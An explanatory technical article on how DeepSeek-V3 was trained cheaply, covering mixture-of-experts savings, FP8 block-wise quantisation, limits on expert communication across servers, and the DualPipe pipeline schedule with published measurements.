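DeepSeek tested the module on models of the same two sizes. The small model again trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the large one on 540 billion.

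| Test | Small model: without → with | Large model: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50.0 → 53.3 | 67.5 → 66.6 |
| GSM8K | 25.4 → 31.4 | 72.3 → 74.0 |
| MATH | 10.7 → 12.6 | 38.6 → 39.8 |
| HumanEval | 20.7 → 26.8 | 44.5 → 53.7 |

Most scores improved here too, especially in programming. The comparison slightly favours the module, because the version with it used more computation to train on the same number of tokens. DeepSeek removed the module before testing, so both versions needed the same amount of computation to run.

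Alternatively, the module can stay in place to speed up writing. It drafts a second token with little computation, and the main model checks the draft while making its next prediction. DeepSeek found that 85–90% of the drafts were acceptable, which made V3 about 1.8 times as fast. Even so, Yang lists the built-in module among the few features that now look dated, along with the three ordinary layers at the start, in *DeepSeek-V3*, the introduction to the series of posts.

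### Less computation, more memory and traffic

Zhao and colleagues give 250 billion FLOPs per token for V3, 2,448 billion for Llama and 394 billion for Alibaba's Qwen 72B, which is a dense model like Llama. V3 has more than nine times as many parameters as the Qwen model but needs about a third less computation per token. DeepSeek-V2, an earlier mixture-of-experts model with 236 billion parameters, needed 155 billion FLOPs per token. V3 has almost three times as many parameters as V2 but needs about 60% more computation per token.

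Zhao and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models match dense ones with an order of magnitude less computation. The saving is that large compared with Llama, but only a factor of 1.6 per token compared with the Qwen model.

The design needs a lot of memory. A token uses only 37 billion parameters, but the next one may need different experts, so all 671 billion have to stay in memory. Yang estimates that training V3 fills 117 of DeepSeek's GPUs, not counting intermediate results. A dense model with 37 billion parameters would do about the same arithmetic per token and fit on seven. The experts have over 40 times as many parameters as everything else in the layers, according to Yang's *Memory*.

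Memory is also a problem when running the finished model. Even at one byte per parameter, V3 is slightly too big for a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes mixture-of-experts as the dominant design for frontier language models but less suitable where memory is limited. It presents a way to convert such models into smaller dense ones.

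The experts for one token are usually on different GPUs, so data also has to travel between GPUs. Zhao and colleagues calculate how long this takes when V3 is answering users. At each layer, the token's vector goes to nine experts at one byte per number and the results return at two bytes per number, about 190 kilobytes in total. If every GPU handles 32 tokens at a time over a 50 GB/s network card, each layer's exchange takes 121 microseconds. Over 61 layers, with two batches taking turns on the network, this limits each user to 67 tokens per second, even if communication is the only delay.

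Training requires the same exchange in the forward pass and a matching one in the backward pass, for far more tokens at once. DeepSeek restricted each token to experts on at most four servers to reduce this traffic.

### How much a sparse model gains over a dense one

V3 needs about a tenth of Llama's computation per token, but this doesn't show how much the design saved, because the two models also differ in training text, settings and final quality. To isolate the design's effect, researchers train sparse models (which use only some of their parameters for each token) and dense ones on the same data, and compare the computation each needs to reach the same loss.

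Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models, keeping the computation per token fixed while increasing the number of experts to choose from, up to 256. The loss fell with each increase, and the sparsest models were best at every compute budget they tried. The advantage over dense models also grew with the compute budget.

They then tested their conclusions on a larger pair of models. The sparse model had 17.5 billion parameters, with 0.85 billion active, and the dense one had 6.1 billion. After training on the same trillion tokens, their losses differed by about 0.01, and the sparse model scored slightly higher on average, 45.5 against 44.0. It used less than a seventh of the computation. Some individual scores differed much more. On BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, the sparse model scored 35.7 and the dense one 48.0.

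This is probably the most useful comparison for V3, because the two sparse designs are alike. V3 uses 5.5% of its parameters for each token, and Ant's model uses 4.9%. The main weakness is the difference in scale, since training V3 took more than 600 times as much computation as training Ant's sparse model.

Other estimates are lower, mostly for less sparse models. Tian and colleagues cite an earlier DeepSeek model that used 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters and performed about as well as a dense model with 7 billion, a 2.5-fold saving. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) studied models with at most 32 large experts, only one of which processed each token. In one example, the saving was 40% at 10²⁰ FLOPs, or a factor of about 1.7. They too found that the saving grows with the number of experts and the size of the run.

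Some of the disagreement comes from how much text the models were trained on. Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that mixture-of-experts models lose their advantage beyond a certain size, but they trained all their models on the same amount of data. Tian and colleagues argue that this left the mixture-of-experts models undertrained. For a budget of 10²² FLOPs, Ludziejewski and colleagues calculate that a dense model does best with 18.8 billion parameters and 89 billion tokens, while a model with 32 experts does best with 12.2 billion active parameters and 137 billion tokens. A company short of good text therefore gains less from a mixture-of-experts model than a company short of GPUs does.

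Researchers also disagree because they hold different things constant. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse and dense models with the same total number of parameters and the same training computation. The sparse models still performed better, but they did best with about 20% of their parameters active, nearly four times V3's proportion. Making a model sparser in this comparison takes away active parameters, whereas in Ant's it adds stored parameters without adding computation, so sparser is always better. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (Liew, Shinzato and Dong, 2026) also found that when memory is the limit, it is better to use a larger share of the experts for each token and to avoid having too many experts.

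DeepSeek's situation was closer to Ant's comparison. V3's parameters fit comfortably when spread over 2,048 GPUs, so GPU time was the scarcer resource. The best choice can be different for someone with a single GPU. Ludziejewski and colleagues estimate that with a training budget of 10²⁴ FLOPs, a dense model is best if the model has to fit in 80 gigabytes, while 16 experts is best if it has to fit in 640.

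All these studies count FLOPs, whereas a company pays for GPU time. Sarkar and colleagues found, as Tian's group did, that the sparsest models they considered were best for a given number of FLOPs. But they estimated that on a cluster of 512 GPUs, the sparsest design would take 1.7 times as long per FLOP as the least sparse one, because of communication and other overheads. The best model for a fixed amount of GPU time was therefore less sparse. They confirmed this by training models with up to 250 billion parameters.

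If the sevenfold saving applied to V3, a dense model of the same quality would need about 260 billion parameters, and training it on the same text at the same speed per GPU would take nearly 19 million GPU-hours. With a 2.5-fold saving, training would take just under 7 million. Both figures may be a little high, because a dense model doesn't have to send tokens between experts and would probably run somewhat faster per GPU. Even the lower figure is more than twice the GPU-hours DeepSeek reported.

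## Training in 8-bit numbers without losing accuracy

DeepSeek also sped up most of the remaining arithmetic by using 8-bit numbers, where other developers mostly used 16-bit ones. In theory, an H800 multiplies matrices twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16, and each number takes half the memory. The risk is that rounding errors build up over two months of training and leave the model worse, or make the loss rise sharply and never recover. According to Zhao and colleagues, no large open model before V3 had been trained in FP8.

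### What an 8-bit number can hold

An FP8 number is a binary version of scientific notation. DeepSeek used a layout called E4M3, which has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent (E) and three for the mantissa (M):

value = ± 2ᴱ⁻⁷ × (1 + M/8)

The exponent sets a power of two, and the mantissa selects one of eight evenly spaced values from that power up to the next. From 1 to 2, the available values are 1, 1.125, 1.25 and so on. From 256 upwards, the values are 32 apart, so 300 becomes 288. Rounding can change a number by up to about 6%, compared with about 0.4% in BF16, which has seven mantissa bits.

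E4M3 also has a narrow range. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, give 448 as its largest value and 1/64 as the smallest with full precision. Below 1/64, the gaps between representable values stop shrinking, and anything under about 0.001 rounds to zero. The largest BF16 value, by comparison, is about 3 × 10³⁸.

Many of the numbers in a model fall outside the E4M3 range. Software therefore divides a group of numbers by a shared scale before converting them, and multiplies by the same scale afterwards. The usual choice is

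scale = largest absolute value in the group ÷ 448

which puts the largest number exactly at the top of the range. Suppose a group contains 0.008, 0.03, 0.33, 4.48 and one outlier, 4,480. The scale is 10, so 0.008 becomes 0.0008 and rounds to zero. If the outlier belongs to a different group, the scale for the other four is 0.01, and they all survive.

| Original value | After conversion and back, with the outlier in the group | With the outlier in another group |
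|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 0 | 0.0081 |
| 0.03 | 0.039 | 0.03 |
| 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 4.48 | 4.38 | 4.48 |

This outlier is a thousand times the next largest value. E4M3 covers a range of about 18 doublings, according to *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026), so an outlier ten times larger than its neighbours does little harm. But the simplest FP8 methods use one scale for a whole tensor (a full grid of numbers, such as the input to a layer), so a single extreme value sets the scale for all the others. In V3, the input to a layer for one 4,096-token passage has 4,096 × 7,168, or about 29 million, values.

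### DeepSeek's recipe

DeepSeek used much smaller groups. Each strip of 128 activations (the numbers that pass between layers) from one token gets its own scale. A token's vector of 7,168 numbers has 56 scales, and an outlier can reduce the accuracy of at most 127 other values. The weights (the model's parameters) get one scale for every 128 × 128 block. At 32 bits per scale, the activation scales add only a quarter of a bit of storage per activation.

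The groups run in the direction in which matrix multiplication adds things up. Each number in the result is a long sum of activations multiplied by weights, and both scales stay constant for 128 products at a time:

result = Σ (activation scale × weight scale × sum of 128 products of 8-bit numbers)

The chip can add 128 products first and apply the scales once, so the small groups cost relatively little.

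The small groups also let DeepSeek use E4M3 for all the matrix multiplications, because a group of 128 numbers usually needs less range than a whole tensor. Earlier systems often used E5M2 for gradients. E5M2 has a fifth exponent bit and reaches 57,344, but it has one fewer mantissa bit, which leaves only four steps per doubling and makes rounding errors twice as large as E4M3's.

Many earlier systems also estimated each scale from the largest values in previous training steps, which saves time but makes the scale inaccurate when a new outlier appears. DeepSeek's software finds the current largest value in each group and sets the scale from that. This adds memory traffic, because the GPU reads the 16-bit activations, writes the 8-bit versions back to memory and then reads them again for the multiplication.

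### Adding up the products

Rounding the inputs loses some precision, and the GPU can lose more when it adds up their products. V3's matrix multiplications often add thousands of products for each result, which Nvidia's GPUs do in special units called Tensor Cores. On Hopper, the chip generation that includes the H100 and H800, the Tensor Cores keep only about 14 bits of an FP8 sum instead of the standard 32.

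Suppose the running total has reached 1,024. With 14 bits, the smallest amount that can change it is 1/8. If the next thousand products are 0.1 each, the chip cuts each one to zero, and the total stays at 1,024 instead of rising to 1,124. DeepSeek tested the effect on two random matrices, with 4,096 products in each sum, and found a maximum relative error of nearly 2%.

The engineers solved this by moving the partial sum out of the Tensor Cores after every 128 products. The GPU's general-purpose units multiply it by the two scales and add it to a 32-bit total, and the Tensor Cores start again from zero. In the example, 128 products of 0.1 add up to only 12.8, and at that size the chip can still register steps of about 0.001. DeepSeek found that 128 was the shortest interval that improved precision significantly without slowing the GPU much. An H800 can work on two sets of products at once,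 so it can keep multiplying one set while it moves the partial sum of the other.

Khattak and Mikaitis independently confirmed the hardware limit. They fed chosen numbers to an H100 and an H200 and found that FP8 sums kept 13 bits after the leading one, or 14 in total, which matches DeepSeek's figure. Nvidia's documentation puts Hopper's precision for these sums between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, according to *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026). American companies training in FP8 on H100s had the same problem, so the export rules did not cause it.

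### What stays in higher precision

DeepSeek kept more bits wherever 8 seemed risky or where the saving would have been small.

| Part of the training run | Format |
|---|---|
| Input table, output stage, router, attention, and the normalisation steps that rescale each token's vector | BF16 or FP32 (32-bit) |
| Master copy of the parameters, and their gradients | FP32 |
| The optimiser's two running averages | BF16 |
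| Results coming back from the experts | BF16 |
| Attention outputs saved for the backward pass | E5M6, a 12-bit format |

The router is sensitive because a small error in its scores can send a token to different experts. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, Nvidia's report on its training software, warns that this could make training unstable and recommends 32-bit numbers for the router. The master copy needs many bits because each training step changes a parameter only slightly. Neighbouring FP8 values are at least 6% apart, so a parameter that should grow by 1% would usually round back to its old value, even if the same step were repeated many times.

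The attention row covers only the step that compares tokens with one another. The large matrix multiplications before and after that step run in FP8, as the experts do. Based on the operation counts given earlier, at least about 86% of V3's arithmetic is in FP8.

### The comparison with BF16

DeepSeek tested the recipe by training two smaller mixture-of-experts models, each once in FP8 and once in BF16. One had about 16 billion parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had about 230 billion and trained on about 0.9 trillion. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss for both models, which DeepSeek considers well within the random variation between training runs.

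A 0.25% difference in loss is small but may not be negligible. At a loss of 2.25, it amounts to almost 0.006, and in its experiments on balancing the experts, DeepSeek treated a difference of 0.005 as evidence that one method was better. However, 0.25% is an upper limit over all of training, so the final gap may have been much smaller. DeepSeek ran the comparison only once at each model size, so it's hard to say how much of the gap was chance. It also reported only loss for this comparison, not test scores.

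Another experiment shows how easily FP8 training can fail. To work out how each parameter should change, the backward pass adds up products across tokens instead of along one token's vector. The strips of 128 then run in the wrong direction, so the software has to regroup the numbers and convert them again. (DeepSeek made some of the scales exact powers of two to limit the extra rounding error.) Square blocks, which had caused no trouble for the weights, would avoid the regrouping because they work in both directions.

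DeepSeek therefore tried 128 × 128 blocks in the part of the backward pass that carries the error from each layer to the one before. A model with about 16 billion parameters, trained on around 300 billion tokens, diverged, meaning its training broke down. DeepSeek hypothesizes that some tokens have far larger gradients than others. A block covers 128 tokens, so one token with large gradients sets the scale for all of them, like the outlier in the table above.

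No one has published a full-size comparison of V3 trained in FP8 and in BF16. Zhao and colleagues explain that such tests are too expensive on the full model, so DeepSeek tried each technique on small models, made a few adjustments at larger scale and then combined them in a single full-size run. V3 had almost three times as many parameters as the larger test model and trained on about 16 times as many tokens, so errors had much longer to build up. The run finished without an irrecoverable jump in the loss, which shows that the recipe was stable enough, but we can't tell from the finished model whether training in BF16 would have made it slightly better.

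Later tests also found little or no loss of accuracy, though all were smaller than V3's training run. In *FP8-Flow-MoE*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) trained a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 200 billion tokens, using a variant of the method that keeps even more of the data in FP8. The loss curve was almost identical to BF16's. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports the same for 160 billion tokens of further training on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. This second result is weaker evidence for V3, because the model was small and already pre-trained.

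Other companies' use of the recipe is probably better evidence that it works at scale. Nvidia now recommends it for Hopper chips and lists MiniMax-M2 and Ant's Ling 2.0 among the large models trained with it. MiniMax and Ant were risking their own money, but a successful FP8 run doesn't show how good the same model would have been in BF16.

### What FP8 saved

FP8 can save computing time, memory and network traffic. The memory saving is fairly well established. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* puts the saving from storing V3's activations in FP8 until the backward pass at about 16 gigabytes per GPU, a fifth of an H800's memory. In Yang's model of DeepSeek's run, only about 18 gigabytes per GPU were free even with FP8 storage, so V3 might barely have fit in BF16. DeepSeek would then have had to discard and recompute more activations, or split the model in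 a way that put more traffic on the slow links.

GPUs also send tokens to their experts in FP8 instead of BF16, which halves the traffic in that direction. The results still come back in BF16, so round-trip traffic falls by a quarter.

The gain in speed is less certain, because DeepSeek published no BF16 timing for V3, but the gain must have been far below the theoretical doubling. Even if a GPU did nothing but arithmetic, doubling the speed of 86% of the work would make training only 1.75 times as fast. Nvidia's engineers found that matrix multiplication took less than half of V3's running time, with the rest going to tasks such as moving and sorting tokens. If matrix multiplication takes half the time in BF16, doubling its speed makes the whole run at most a third faster, before counting the time spent converting numbers.

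Nvidia reports an overall gain of roughly 10–25% from FP8 for large mixture-of-experts models. The most direct test on Hopper chips is less encouraging. Wang and colleagues trained the full 671-billion-parameter design on 256 GPUs and measured the speed with BF16, with Nvidia's standard version of the block-wise recipe, and with their own reworked version. The table gives the speeds in tokens per second per GPU.

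| GPUs sharing each set of experts | BF16 | Standard FP8 | Reworked FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,109 | 1,146 (+3%) | 1,176 (+6%) |
| 16 | 939 | 938 (0%) | 1,012 (+8%) |
| 32 | 671 | 644 (−4%) | 779 (+16%) |

The standard version gained almost nothing because it spent so much time converting numbers between formats. It also sometimes used more memory. In one set-up it needed 73 gigabytes per GPU, compared with 64 for BF16 and 56 for the reworked version. The researchers count up to twelve conversions for each forward and backward pass through a mixture-of-experts layer with the method in DeepSeek's technical report, and two with their own.

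DeepSeek probably did better than the standard version, because it sends tokens between GPUs in FP8 rather than BF16. In a separate test with data of V3's size on 32 GPUs, Wang's group found that FP8 made this transfer 1.63 times as fast, even including the conversions. But they turned off the feature that overlaps communication with computation, which DeepSeek relied on heavily. Faster transfers save less time when a GPU can compute while it waits for data.

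Some of the overhead arises because Hopper has no instruction for multiplying matrices with a separate scale for each small group of numbers, according to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026). Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, has one, with a scale for every 32 numbers. Khattak and Mikaitis also found that Blackwell's B200 keeps 25 bits after the leading one in FP8 sums, up from 13 on Hopper, so a team using Blackwell doesn't need to move partial sums out of the Tensor Cores as DeepSeek did. When Nvidia trained V3 on its Blackwell-based GB200 chips, each GPU ran at 1,048 TFLOP/s in FP8 and 857 in BF16, a gain of 22%. DeepSeek's gain on the H800 was probably smaller, since Hopper does the scaling more slowly.

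If FP8 made DeepSeek's run 10% faster, pre-training in BF16 would have taken about 2.93 million GPU-hours instead of 2.66 million. If it made the run 25% faster, BF16 would have taken 3.33 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, the saving would be between about $0.5 million and $1.3 million. That is useful, but far less than the saving from mixture-of-experts, which was a factor of 2.5 even on the lower estimate.

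## Keeping the GPUs busy despite slower links

Reducing and speeding up the arithmetic saves GPU-hours only if the GPUs aren't waiting for data. V3's design made waiting likely, because DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 GPUs in eight servers. Most tokens therefore had to be sent to other servers and back at nearly every layer. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the ratio of computation to communication at about 1:1. If each GPU had computed and communicated in turn, it would have spent about half its time waiting, and the run would have needed nearly twice the GPU-hours.

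### How DeepSeek divided the model

The engineers combined several ways of dividing the work:

- Pipeline parallelism gives successive layers to different GPUs. DeepSeek used 16 stages with about four of the 61 layers in each.
- Expert parallelism spreads the experts of one layer over several GPUs. Each of the 64 GPUs in a group holds four of a layer's 256 routed experts, plus its own copy of other parts of the layer, such as attention.
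- Data parallelism trains identical copies on different text and combines their gradients after each step. With 2,048 GPUs and 16 stages, there are 128 GPUs per stage, or two groups of 64. Each of the 128 works on its own share of the batch, which at full size was 120 passages of 4,096 tokens.

The optimiser's data takes up 8 of the 14 bytes that each parameter needs. Every copy of the model would otherwise store the same optimiser data, so DeepSeek divided it among the copies.

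DeepSeek didn't train V3 with tensor parallelism, another common method, which cuts individual matrices into slices and gives each slice to a different GPU. Each GPU then has only part of the result, and the GPUs have to combine their parts in every layer, both forwards and backwards, so the method needs very fast links. Zhao and colleagues say they avoided it in training because of the H800's reduced NVLink bandwidth. It might not have suited V3 on faster chips either. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, slicing experts that are already small makes the GPUs less efficient at multiplying their matrices.

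Without tensor parallelism, each GPU needed more memory, so DeepSeek had to save memory in other ways. Besides using the FP8 storage and recomputation described earlier, it kept a running average of the parameters in the servers' ordinary memory instead of on the GPUs. It used this average to estimate the model's final performance early. The multi-token prediction module also shared the main model's input table and output stage, which together hold nearly two billion parameters.

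### At most four servers per token

A GPU can send data to another server over InfiniBand at about 40 GB/s, a quarter of the speed of NVLink inside a server. So DeepSeek tried to send as little as possible over InfiniBand.

A token's vector has 7,168 numbers, so in FP8 it takes 7,168 bytes, plus up to 3% for the scales. The simplest method, sending a separate copy to each of the token's eight routed experts, moves 57,344 bytes over InfiniBand if all eight are in other servers. But experts in the same server can share one copy. DeepSeek's software sends that copy to the GPU in the same position in the other server, so GPU 3, for example, sends to GPU 3. The receiving GPU then forwards it over NVLink to the GPUs that hold the experts.

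The saving depends on how many servers hold a token's eight experts. If the router picked eight of the 256 experts at random, they would be spread over 5.3 of the eight servers on average. DeepSeek limited each token to at most four. Each server holds 32 of a layer's experts, and the router scores a server by adding the token's two highest affinities for experts on it. The router keeps the four servers with the highest totals and picks the eight experts with the highest affinities from those.

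The results return in BF16, at twice the size. The software adds up each server's results before sending them back, so again only one vector per server crosses InfiniBand.

| Method | Copies each way | Bytes out (FP8) | Bytes back (BF16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy per expert, all in other servers | 8 | 57,344 | 114,688 |
| One copy per server, experts picked at random | 5.3 | about 38,000 | about 76,000 |
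| One copy per server, at most four servers | 4 | 28,672 | 57,344 |

One of the four servers can be the token's own, and then only three copies have to cross.

For a passage of 4,096 tokens, sending four copies each way moves a total of 352 megabytes per layer, which takes 8.8 milliseconds at 40 GB/s. The online technical note *expert parallelism* gives the traffic for eight copies in BF16 as 468 megabytes in each direction. FP8 and the four-server limit together cut that two-way total by more than 60%. The forward computation for the same layer takes about 13 milliseconds at the average speed of DeepSeek's GPUs while they were busy. Even under good conditions, communication therefore takes about two-thirds as long as computation, close to DeepSeek's ratio of 1:1.

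NVLink can carry this traffic without adding delay, because delivering eight copies at 160 GB/s takes less time than sending four over InfiniBand, and the software does both at once. DeepSeek calculated that each token could use up to 13 routed experts without increasing communication time.

The limit may reduce accuracy somewhat, because a token can lose its best expert if the other experts on that server suit it poorly. For example, a server whose two highest affinities are 0.9 and 0.1 ranks below one with 0.6 and 0.5. Zhao and colleagues list the routing rule among the techniques they tested on small models, but the accuracy figure they give is for FP8.

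### Why a pipeline leaves GPUs idle

Dividing the layers into stages creates another kind of waiting. At the start of a training step, the last stage waits until some text has passed through the other 15. At the end, it finishes early and waits while the backward pass continues to the first stage. Engineers reduce the waste by splitting each batch into micro-batches, so that a stage can pass one on and start the next. In the standard schedule, 1F1B ("one forward, one backward"), each stage then alternates between the forward pass of one micro-batch and the backward pass of another. Adding micro-batches doesn't lengthen the waiting at the start and end, so the waiting becomes a smaller share of the step.

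A newer schedule, ZB1P, splits the backward pass in two. One part computes the error signal that the previous stage needs to continue. The other computes how to change the stage's own parameters. No other stage needs that second result immediately, so the GPU can compute it when it would otherwise be idle.

### How DualPipe hides communication

DeepSeek's own schedule, DualPipe, splits the backward pass in the same way, but its main purpose is to hide communication. DeepSeek has published the code and says it used DualPipe to train V3 and R1.

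DualPipe divides the work on a micro-batch into four parts: attention, dispatch (sending tokens to their experts), expert computation, and combine (bringing the results back). Dispatch and combine mainly use the network, and the other two use the GPU's arithmetic units. For a single micro-batch the parts have to run in order, so either the network or the arithmetic units would always be waiting. DualPipe therefore pairs the forward pass of one micro-batch, A, with the backward pass of another, B. A simplified cycle looks like this:

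| Step | The GPU computes | The network carries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B's backward pass through the experts | A's tokens to their experts |
| 2 | A's forward pass through the experts | B's error signals back from the experts |
| 3 | B's backward pass through attention | A's results back from the experts |
| 4 | A's forward pass through the next layer's attention | B's error signals to the experts of the layer before |

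After step 4, A is one layer further forward and B one layer further back, and the cycle repeats. A and B don't need each other's results, so the GPU can always work on one while the other's data is travelling. If a transfer takes longer than the computation running alongside it, the GPU can fill the gap with the part of B's backward pass that deals with the parameters.

DualPipe also feeds micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends, with half travelling from position 1 to position 16 and half going the opposite way. This shortens the wait at the start, because GPUs at both ends have work immediately. To handle both directions, the GPUs at position 1 hold the first and last stages, those at position 2 hold the second and fifteenth, and so on.

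The technical report gives formulas for the time each GPU spends idle in one training step. P is the number of pipeline stages, F the time for one stage's forward pass, B the time for its full backward pass, W the part of B spent on the parameters, and FB the time for a forward and a backward pass that overlap. The example uses P = 16, F = 1, B = 2, W = 1 and FB = 3.

| Schedule | Idle time | Example | Copies of the parameters |
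|---|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | (P − 1)(F + B) | 15 × 3 = 45 | 1 |
| ZB1P | (P − 1)(F + B − 2W) | 15 × 1 = 15 | 1 |
| DualPipe | (P/2 − 1)(FB + B − 3W) | 7 × 2 = 14 | 2 |

DualPipe has less than a third of the idle time of 1F1B, but only one unit less than ZB1P. Its main advantage over ZB1P is that it overlaps communication with computation, which the example leaves out. An overlapped pair takes 3 units because the transfers happen during the computation. If the transfers took as long as the computation and didn't overlap with it, the pair would take 6 units. With 120 micro-batches per step, overlapping would save up to 360 units.

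### Measurements on 2,048 GPUs

The best published evidence of how well this worked is the network test that supplied the step times used earlier. DeepSeek had built what Zhao and colleagues call a multi-plane network, in which each of a server's eight GPUs connects to a separate network, or plane. GPU 3 in every server, for example, is on plane 3. This suits the routing described above, in which tokens cross between servers only to a GPU in the same position. Two layers of 64-port switches can connect 2,048 GPUs in one plane, so eight planes could connect 16,384.

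The engineers rewired the cluster as a more conventional single-plane network and trained V3 on both.

| | Multi-plane | Single-plane |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per day | 272.80 billion | 272.52 billion |
| Time per step | 19.926 s | 19.946 s |
| Overlapped forward and backward passes | 13.95 s | 14.00 s |
| Passes running alone | 3.60 s | 3.60 s |
| Idle time | 2.06 s | 2.03 s |
| Parameter update | 0.29 s | 0.31 s |

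The multi-plane network didn't make training faster, as the difference in speed was 0.1%. It has room to grow with only two layers of switches, which makes it cheaper than a three-layer design. But the switches in one plane can already connect 2,048 GPUs, and export rules kept DeepSeek's cluster to about that size, so the company had little use for the extra capacity.

DualPipe could overlap communication with computation during 70% of the training step, when GPUs ran paired forward and backward passes. For another 18%, at the start and end, they ran unpaired passes, so computation probably didn't hide all of the communication.

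The GPUs were idle for about 10% of the step, more than the formula suggests. If each micro-batch was one 4,096-token passage, as Edward Yang assumes in *Memory*, the example has 14 idle units and 360 units of work, so idle time would be under 4% of the total. With two passages per micro-batch, it would be 7%. The rest of the gap could come partly from unpaired passes, which take longer because their communication isn't overlapped with computation, and from unequal stages, since 61 layers don't divide evenly by 16.

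DeepSeek did not publish a timing for V3 without the overlap, so its claim that nearly all communication was hidden rests on its own account. Nvidia's tests on H100s support the claim. In those tests, exchanging tokens took 30–40% of each V3 training step, even with a fast communication library. After Nvidia's engineers paired forward and backward passes, much as DualPipe does, the communication time not hidden behind computation fell below 5% of the step. If nothing else changed, that would make each step about 26–37% shorter.

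### What the overlap costs

Feeding the pipeline from both ends means that each GPU holds two stages instead of one, so the cluster stores twice as many copies of every parameter. DeepSeek said this did not increase memory use significantly, because it had spread the experts across so many GPUs. By a rough count, each stage puts about 1.5 billion parameters on a GPU. At 2 bytes for each parameter and 4 for its gradient, the second stage takes about 9 gigabytes, which fits but is more than a tenth of an H800's memory. The intermediate results need only a sixteenth more memory than with 1F1B.

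Communication also takes up part of the GPU's computing hardware. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the H800's 132 streaming multiprocessors, the processor blocks that normally do the arithmetic, to manage the exchange of tokens. These 20 blocks send data over InfiniBand, forward arriving tokens over NVLink and add up the experts' results, while their matrix-multiplication units are unused. The engineers wrote parts of the communication software in PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language, to reduce interference with the blocks still doing arithmetic.

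Twenty blocks are 15% of the chip. Nvidia found that reserving that many on an H100 made matrix multiplication roughly 20% less efficient. Since matrix multiplication takes up about half of V3's running time, the whole step could be about 10% shorter without this loss.

In its papers, DeepSeek asked chip makers to add separate hardware for these tasks, but better software has since freed most of the blocks. According to DeepSeek's documentation for its communication library, *DeepEP* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), version 2 needs only four to six blocks for training like V3's, down from 24, with equal or better performance. The published tests include Hopper chips, the H800's generation. Much of the loss therefore came from the software available in 2024, and DeepSeek could now train V3 on the same GPUs with more of each chip doing arithmetic.

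### Simpler versions of DualPipe

On the day DeepSeek released the DualPipe code in February 2025, Qi, Wan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *DualPipe could be better without the Dual* that the method was more complicated than it needed to be. The two halves of its pipeline mirror each other, so positions 1 and 16 hold the same two stages and follow the same schedule. The pipeline therefore needs only half the positions if each micro-batch travels down the line and then back up in a V shape.

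The V-shaped schedule can then divide the layers into twice as many stages on the same number of GPUs, so each GPU holds half as many parameters as with DualPipe. In the example above, idle time rises from 14 units to 15. Traffic between stages doubles, but Qi and colleagues argue that this matters little because that traffic is small compared with the traffic between experts. DeepSeek seems to have agreed, since it added the schedule to its code as DualPipeV.

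Nvidia's version also feeds the pipeline from only one end. It takes the ordinary 1F1B schedule, merges the forward pass of one micro-batch with the backward pass of a neighbouring one, and adds one extra micro-batch at the start so that the merged passes never depend on each other. Nvidia found this faster than DualPipeV when each GPU holds many small groups of layers, and close in speed with long pipelines and many micro-batches. Pairing forward and backward passes therefore seems to be the important part of DualPipe, and engineers can get most of the benefit without its second copy of the parameters.

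The gain also depends on the model and the software. The University of Washington's *Introducing Piper* (2026) describes a system for building such schedules and tests it on two small mixture-of-experts models. On the 1-billion-parameter model, DualPipeV was 13% faster than 1F1B. On the 9-billion-parameter model, it was 10% faster than a more advanced form of 1F1B in the same system, and 6% faster than Nvidia's software running a similar schedule. In TorchTitan, another training framework, switching the smaller model to DualPipeV gained only 3%, which the researchers attribute to unintended waits between forward and backward work. V3 probably gained far more than 13%, because communication would otherwise have taken about half of its training time. A less careful implementation could still have lost much of that benefit.

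### How much the slower links still cost

The H800's reduced NVLink bandwidth probably slowed DeepSeek's final training run very little. InfiniBand limited the speed of the token exchange, and an H100 server with the same network cards would have sent data between servers no faster. The H100's NVLink would have delivered the tokens inside each server in less than half the time, but the H800's NVLink already finished those transfers before InfiniBand finished its own.

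Nvidia's measurements show the same bottleneck on H100s. Sending tokens to experts took 0.66 milliseconds when the experts were on eight GPUs, which can all be in one server. With experts spread over 64 GPUs, it took 4.63 milliseconds, seven times as long, even with Nvidia's optimised library, and 9.16 milliseconds with the standard method. So teams training V3 on unrestricted H100s also have to hide communication, and they give up processor blocks to do it. This fits the training speeds compared earlier, where DeepSeek's H800s were faster than the H100s in Nvidia's test.

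That comparison doesn't show what DeepSeek's engineers could have done with H100s. Tensor parallelism would at least have been practical, and they might have designed a different model, because faster NVLink would have let each token use more experts per server without adding communication time. DeepSeek chose the number of experts, the four-server limit and the pipeline with the H800 in mind, so any loss from the slower links may be in the model's quality rather than its training speed, though no published experiment measures this.

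DeepSeek also needed engineers who could write communication software at the level of individual processor instructions, and the 2.788 million GPU-hours don't include their time. It isn't clear how much of that work the export rules made necessary, because a team with H100s would have needed much of the same software. By releasing DualPipe and DeepEP, DeepSeek also made the work easier for everyone else, including American companies with faster chips.

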